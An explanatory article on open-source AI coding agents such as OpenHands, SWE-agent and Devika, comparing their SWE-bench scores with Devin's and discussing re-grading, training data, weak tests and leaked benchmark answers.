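The last change to Devika's repository was on 25 September 2025. Active development may have ended earlier, since even a small edit to the README counts as a change. The project's description now directs visitors to Opcode, "the second iteration of Devika". This is probably the desktop program of that name for managing Claude Code. If so, Devika's successor, like Agent Canvas, is an interface for another company's agent. The desktop program's latest release came out on 31 August 2025, according to GitPedia's *Opcode*.

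### Why OpenHands lasted

Neither an early lead in working code nor a lack of investor interest explains the difference. In the spring of 2024, Mufeed told AIM that OpenDevin had started with only a README and was making slow progress, whereas Devika already had a base that other people could extend. Investors were approaching him as well.

The projects differed most clearly in who worked on them and how much time they had. Mufeed built Devika in his free time while running a security company, and said he had no particular plans to make it a product. OpenDevin attracted researchers who had already developed coding and browsing agents, and three of its leading contributors then made it their main work, with money to hire staff. In OpenDevin's early weeks, Brennan spent a holiday answering questions and getting other people's changes reviewed and merged, which he believes helped contributors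 feel invested in the project. By 2026 Devika had 47 contributors, about a tenth as many as OpenHands.

This account comes largely from OpenHands' founders, who had reason to credit their own decisions. It is not known why Mufeed stopped working on Devika or whether he ever turned down an investment. Devika's fixed chain of prompts may also have held it back, but there is no way to tell how much without a benchmark score.

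## How the open agents' scores compare with Devin's, and the research that followed

SWE-agent offers the most direct comparison with Devin because its developers ran it on the full SWE-bench, from which Cognition drew the sample it used to test Devin. Devin resolved 79 of 570 tasks (13.86%), and SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo resolved 286 of 2,294 (12.47%). The gap of 1.4 percentage points is too small to show which agent was better.

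### Devin and SWE-agent

Each agent would have scored somewhat differently on a different selection of similar GitHub issues. For a resolve rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, the usual 95% range is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This gives about 11.0 to 16.7% for Devin and 11.1 to 13.8% for SWE-agent, whose range is narrower because it attempted four times as many tasks. This range for Devin is slightly wider than the estimate for a run on all 2,294 tasks because it also allows for SWE-bench itself being a sample of possible issues. By the same method, Devin's lead is 1.4 points, plus or minus about 3.1, so SWE-agent may have been the better of the two.

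*AutoCodeRover* (2024), which introduced a rival agent from the National University of Singapore, includes a fairer comparison of SWE-agent and Devin, on the same 570 tasks. SWE-agent resolved 77 and Devin 79. A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance, however many tasks both agents resolved. Both results came from the agents' own developers, so the grading programs may have differed.

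AutoCodeRover resolved 72 of the 570 tasks. Its developers also reported a score of 107, which they described as higher than Devin's, but that score counts a task as resolved if any of three runs succeeded. A user without the hidden tests would not know which of the three patches to accept, so 72 is the score to compare with Devin's, which came from a single attempt.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made another early comparison with Devin using MAGIS, a system in which GPT-4 plays a manager, a repository custodian, developers and quality-assurance engineers. MAGIS scored 13.94% on a different quarter of SWE-bench from Devin's. Of the 140 tasks in both samples, MAGIS resolved 21 and Devin 18, again too small a difference to rank them.

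In June 2024, a newer version of AutoCodeRover provided clearer evidence that an open agent had passed Devin's published score. Running on GPT-4o, it resolved 18.83% of the full benchmark, with a 95% range of about 17.2 to 20.4%, entirely above Devin's range. However, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, too late for Cognition's March test, so the result does not show that AutoCodeRover had the better scaffold.

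### Re-grading Devin's patches

OpenDevin contributors checked their own evaluation program by grading the patches that Cognition had released. They had modified the original SWE-bench grader to reuse installed software environments and to try a second method of applying a patch if the first failed.

Of the 79 successes Cognition reported, 76 passed again. The other three patches, including the one for scikit-learn task 10870, could not be applied because Devin's changes to test files clashed with the developers' tests. Cognition's grader restored the original test files first, which would have removed the clash. OpenDevin's contributors remarked that Cognition's procedure did not seem to match SWE-bench's, but these three cases are weak evidence that Devin had failed to fix the bugs.

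Seven of the 491 reported failures passed, bringing the total to 83 of 570, or 14.6%, slightly higher than Cognition's figure. Counting the three disputed patches would raise it to 86, or 15.1%. The grading supported Cognition's claim, even though the graders were building a competitor. Still, it changed the verdict on ten tasks, while Devin and SWE-agent differed by only two on the same set.

The contributors also ran the reference patches, which are the developers' own fixes, and 120 of the 491 failed. No agent can get credit for those tasks. Without them, Devin resolved 83 of 450, or 18.4%. Removing them could only raise its score, because all 120 came from Devin's recorded failures. The 18.4% is not comparable with SWE-agent's 12.47%, which still includes such tasks.

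The faults may lie partly in the grading environment rather than the tasks. OpenAI later found that some SWE-bench tests could fail because of the operating system or the version of Python. When it released SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on a new grading program that runs in Docker containers, so that everyone can use the same environment. The 120 failures show how unreliable grading was in early 2024, but they don't prove that a fifth of the tasks were impossible.

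### OpenHands' scores

OpenHands mostly reported scores on SWE-bench Lite during 2024. Wang and colleagues estimated that a run on the full benchmark would cost $6,900. A May 2024 update to the project's README, recorded on the GitHub page *A competitive Web Browsing agent*, listed a score of 25% on Lite without naming the model. The OpenHands paper then reported 26% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Scores on Lite cannot be compared with Devin's because Lite is easier. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo scored 12.47% on the full benchmark, 18.0% on Lite and 22.4% on Verified, according to *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026).

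In the published results for SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover, the full-benchmark score was between 65% and 80% of the Lite score. At those ratios, OpenHands' 26% on Lite would correspond to roughly 17 to 21% on the full benchmark. OpenHands had therefore probably passed Devin's March score by the time of the paper, but this estimate relies on two other agents, and confirming it would require testing OpenHands and Devin on the same tasks.

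The later scores come from Neubig and Wang's *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, All Hands AI's *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, and Wizwand's collection of results, *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*.

| Date | Model used by OpenHands | Subset | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Not stated | Lite | 25% |
| 2024 paper | GPT-4o | Lite | 22.0% |
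| 2024 paper | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | Lite | 26.0% |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | Lite | 41.7% |
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | Verified | 53% |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt | Verified | 60.6% |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, best of five attempts | Verified | 66.4% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 79.0% |

Better models account for much of the increase. In the 2024 paper, the same version of the agent scored 22% with GPT-4o but only 6 or 7% (the paper gives both figures) with the smaller GPT-4o mini. SWE-agent's score on Verified rose from 22.4% with GPT-4 to 33.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

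The increase from 26% to 41.7% on Lite is harder to attribute, because Neubig and Wang listed three changes without reporting how much each contributed. The changes were the October model, fixes that helped the agent move between folders, and a switch to function calling, the kind of structured tool use that CodeAct was originally an alternative to. Anthropic's entry for the October model, with a simple set of tools, scored 49.0% on Verified, only four points below OpenHands, so most of the gain probably came from the model.

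In 2025, the software around the model raised OpenHands' score from 60.6% to 66.4%. OpenHands ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on each task and discarded patches that failed a set of checks. A second model, called a critic, scored the remaining patches, and OpenHands submitted the highest-scoring one.

All Hands AI trained the critic on records of earlier runs to predict a value for each action. The last action in a run had a value of 1 if the patch passed the tests and 0 if it failed. Each earlier action had 0.99 times the value of the action after it, so the first action in a successful 50-step run had a value of about 0.61. Unlike AutoCodeRover's figure of 107, the 66.4% is a score for one submitted patch per task, chosen without seeing the hidden tests. The method requires five runs of the agent per task instead of one.

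Scores also depend on the settings used. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified, about 17 points less than All Hands AI had reported for one attempt. This run used the same settings as the paper's other experiments, and the paper notes that entries on the public leaderboard often involve many more attempts or steps.

Wizwand's collection also shows OpenHands slightly ahead of mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5 (79.0% against 77.8%). With Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, SWE-agent reached 76.0% and mini-SWE-agent 68.4%. SWE-agent scored higher than mini-SWE-agent, its smaller successor, with five of the six models that had scores for both, though several of the gaps could be due to chance.

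### Agents that took other approaches

AutoCodeRover and Agentless came out within months of Devin's launch, but neither was built on any of the three open projects. Their developers questioned whether an agent needed a general-purpose shell.

AutoCodeRover gives the model functions that search code by its structure. For example, when a Django issue mentions the method `add_item` and the module `syndication.views`, the model can search for the method by name, and AutoCodeRover finds it by parsing the code instead of matching text. A search for a class returns only an outline, which keeps the prompt short. After each round of searches, the model decides whether it has enough information. Once it does, a second agent writes the patch, with up to three tries if the result is badly formed.

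*AutoCodeRover* reports that its agent resolved 57 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.43 a task, while SWE-agent resolved 54 at $2.51. The two agents had only 31 resolved tasks in common and resolved 80 between them, which suggests that their ways of searching suited different bugs.

Agentless, from researchers at the University of Illinois, follows a fixed procedure instead of letting the model choose its next action. The model narrows the search from files to functions to lines and writes several candidate patches, which the software then tests and ranks. With GPT-4o, Agentless resolved 27.3% of Lite, according to Wang and colleagues, while OpenHands resolved 22% with the same model.

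Agentless's result was a serious challenge to the open agents in 2024. If a fixed procedure could do as well or better, letting an agent choose each action added cost without a clear benefit. The result did not settle whether this was also true of later models, which were much better at planning and recovering from errors. Agentless's method of checking patches remained useful, and All Hands AI adopted its tests to filter out bad attempts before the critic chose one.

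### Training data and open models

OpenHands and SWE-agent more directly influenced research into training. A scaffold can run a model on thousands of programming tasks and record every action, and researchers can then train a new model on the successful runs. The tasks need working tests and should preferably come from outside SWE-bench, so that the model isn't later evaluated on problems it was trained on.

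SWE-Gym, led by Jiayi Pan, who also worked on the OpenHands paper, supplied tasks for training agents. After training with SWE-Gym, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) resolved 10.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, using OpenHands as its scaffold. All Hands AI later trained its critic on runs from SWE-Gym tasks.

*SWE-Dev* (2025) also used OpenHands. Training raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on Verified from 1.6% to 13.6%. A 32-billion-parameter version scored 36.6%, which was 3.4 points above GPT-4o. The company behind OpenHands also worked with Mistral on Devstral, an open model for coding agents. Devstral 2 scored 62.8% on Verified with mini-SWE-agent, according to Vals AI.

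The SWE-bench team built SWE-smith, which produces training tasks by introducing bugs into working code. The team used SWE-smith's data to train SWE-agent-LM, a 32-billion-parameter model that resolved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified using SWE-agent. By March 2026, *daVinci-Env* had reported 62.4% for another model of that size, also using SWE-agent, and 66.0% for a 72-billion-parameter model. Both 32-billion-parameter models started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so the 22-point gain probably came more from training than from the starting model or the scaffold.

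Other researchers used the open agents in benchmark studies. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* compared agents on recent issues, and OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) adapted SWE-agent and Agentless to eight programming languages. With the adapted SWE-agent, GPT-4o resolved 25.8% of the easy Python tasks but none of the easy ones in TypeScript or JavaScript. Good results on SWE-bench's Python projects therefore did not carry over to other languages. None of these studies builds on Devika.

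### Weak tests and leaked answers

A patch can pass SWE-bench's tests without fixing the problem properly. AutoCodeRover's developers compared the agent's patches for 78 resolved Lite tasks with the reference patches and judged 51 correct. In many of the other cases, the agent had changed the right method in the wrong way.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined whether project maintainers would accept patches that had passed the benchmark. METR first removed stray debugging files so that they would not count against the agents. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches and would have rejected about half, according to *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026). Maintainers may reject a patch for its style as well as its behaviour, so the rejection rate reflects how much work remains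 before patches are usable, not how often they are wrong.

Some tests in Verified are still too strict, despite OpenAI's screening in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. One task from the code checker pylint requires a function called `get_annotation`, but the issue doesn't mention that name, so a solution that uses any other name fails. In a sympy task, the tests cover three separate bugs but the issue describes only one.

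The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks in a group that OpenAI chose to examine because models struggled with it. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, though the tasks OpenAI did not examine may also have faults.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce details of some fixes. In one case, Gemini received only a task's ID and returned the wording of the issue and the corrected line of code.

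The two faults make high scores hard to interpret. According to Vals AI, Claude Opus 5 resolved 97.0% of Verified with mini-SWE-agent, failing only 15 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. Memory of the original fixes is a likely reason, although a capable model may also guess some of the hidden requirements.

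New tasks reduce the problem of leaked answers. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, the best agent resolved 19.25% of recent issues in 2025, less than half of OpenHands' score on Verified with the same settings. Some of the new tasks may have been harder, but agents did better on new issues from the projects used in SWE-bench (22.96%) than on those from other projects (18.89%), even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. This is consistent with the models knowing the SWE-bench projects from training.

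### SWE-bench in late 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with tasks in several programming languages. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and did not name a replacement, as *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* recounts.

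Other laboratories kept using Verified for a time. Anthropic reported 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, according to Steel.dev. By September, Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because scores were close to the maximum. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained*, OpenHands now rates the benchmark's risk of leaked answers as high. OpenHands also has its own index, which covers five areas of software engineering.

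OpenHands reported results from EvoClaw, a benchmark in which an agent makes a series of changes to the same codebase and has to keep earlier features working. The best system in the benchmark's first release, OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38.03%, whereas leading agents often scored above 80% on isolated tasks.

Researchers still use SWE-bench for smaller experiments. *PG-SFT* (2026), which studies how to train agents without making them forget other skills, tested models on 89 SWE-bench Lite tasks in October. Leaked answers matter less when researchers compare training methods on the same starting model, because every version begins with the same knowledge.
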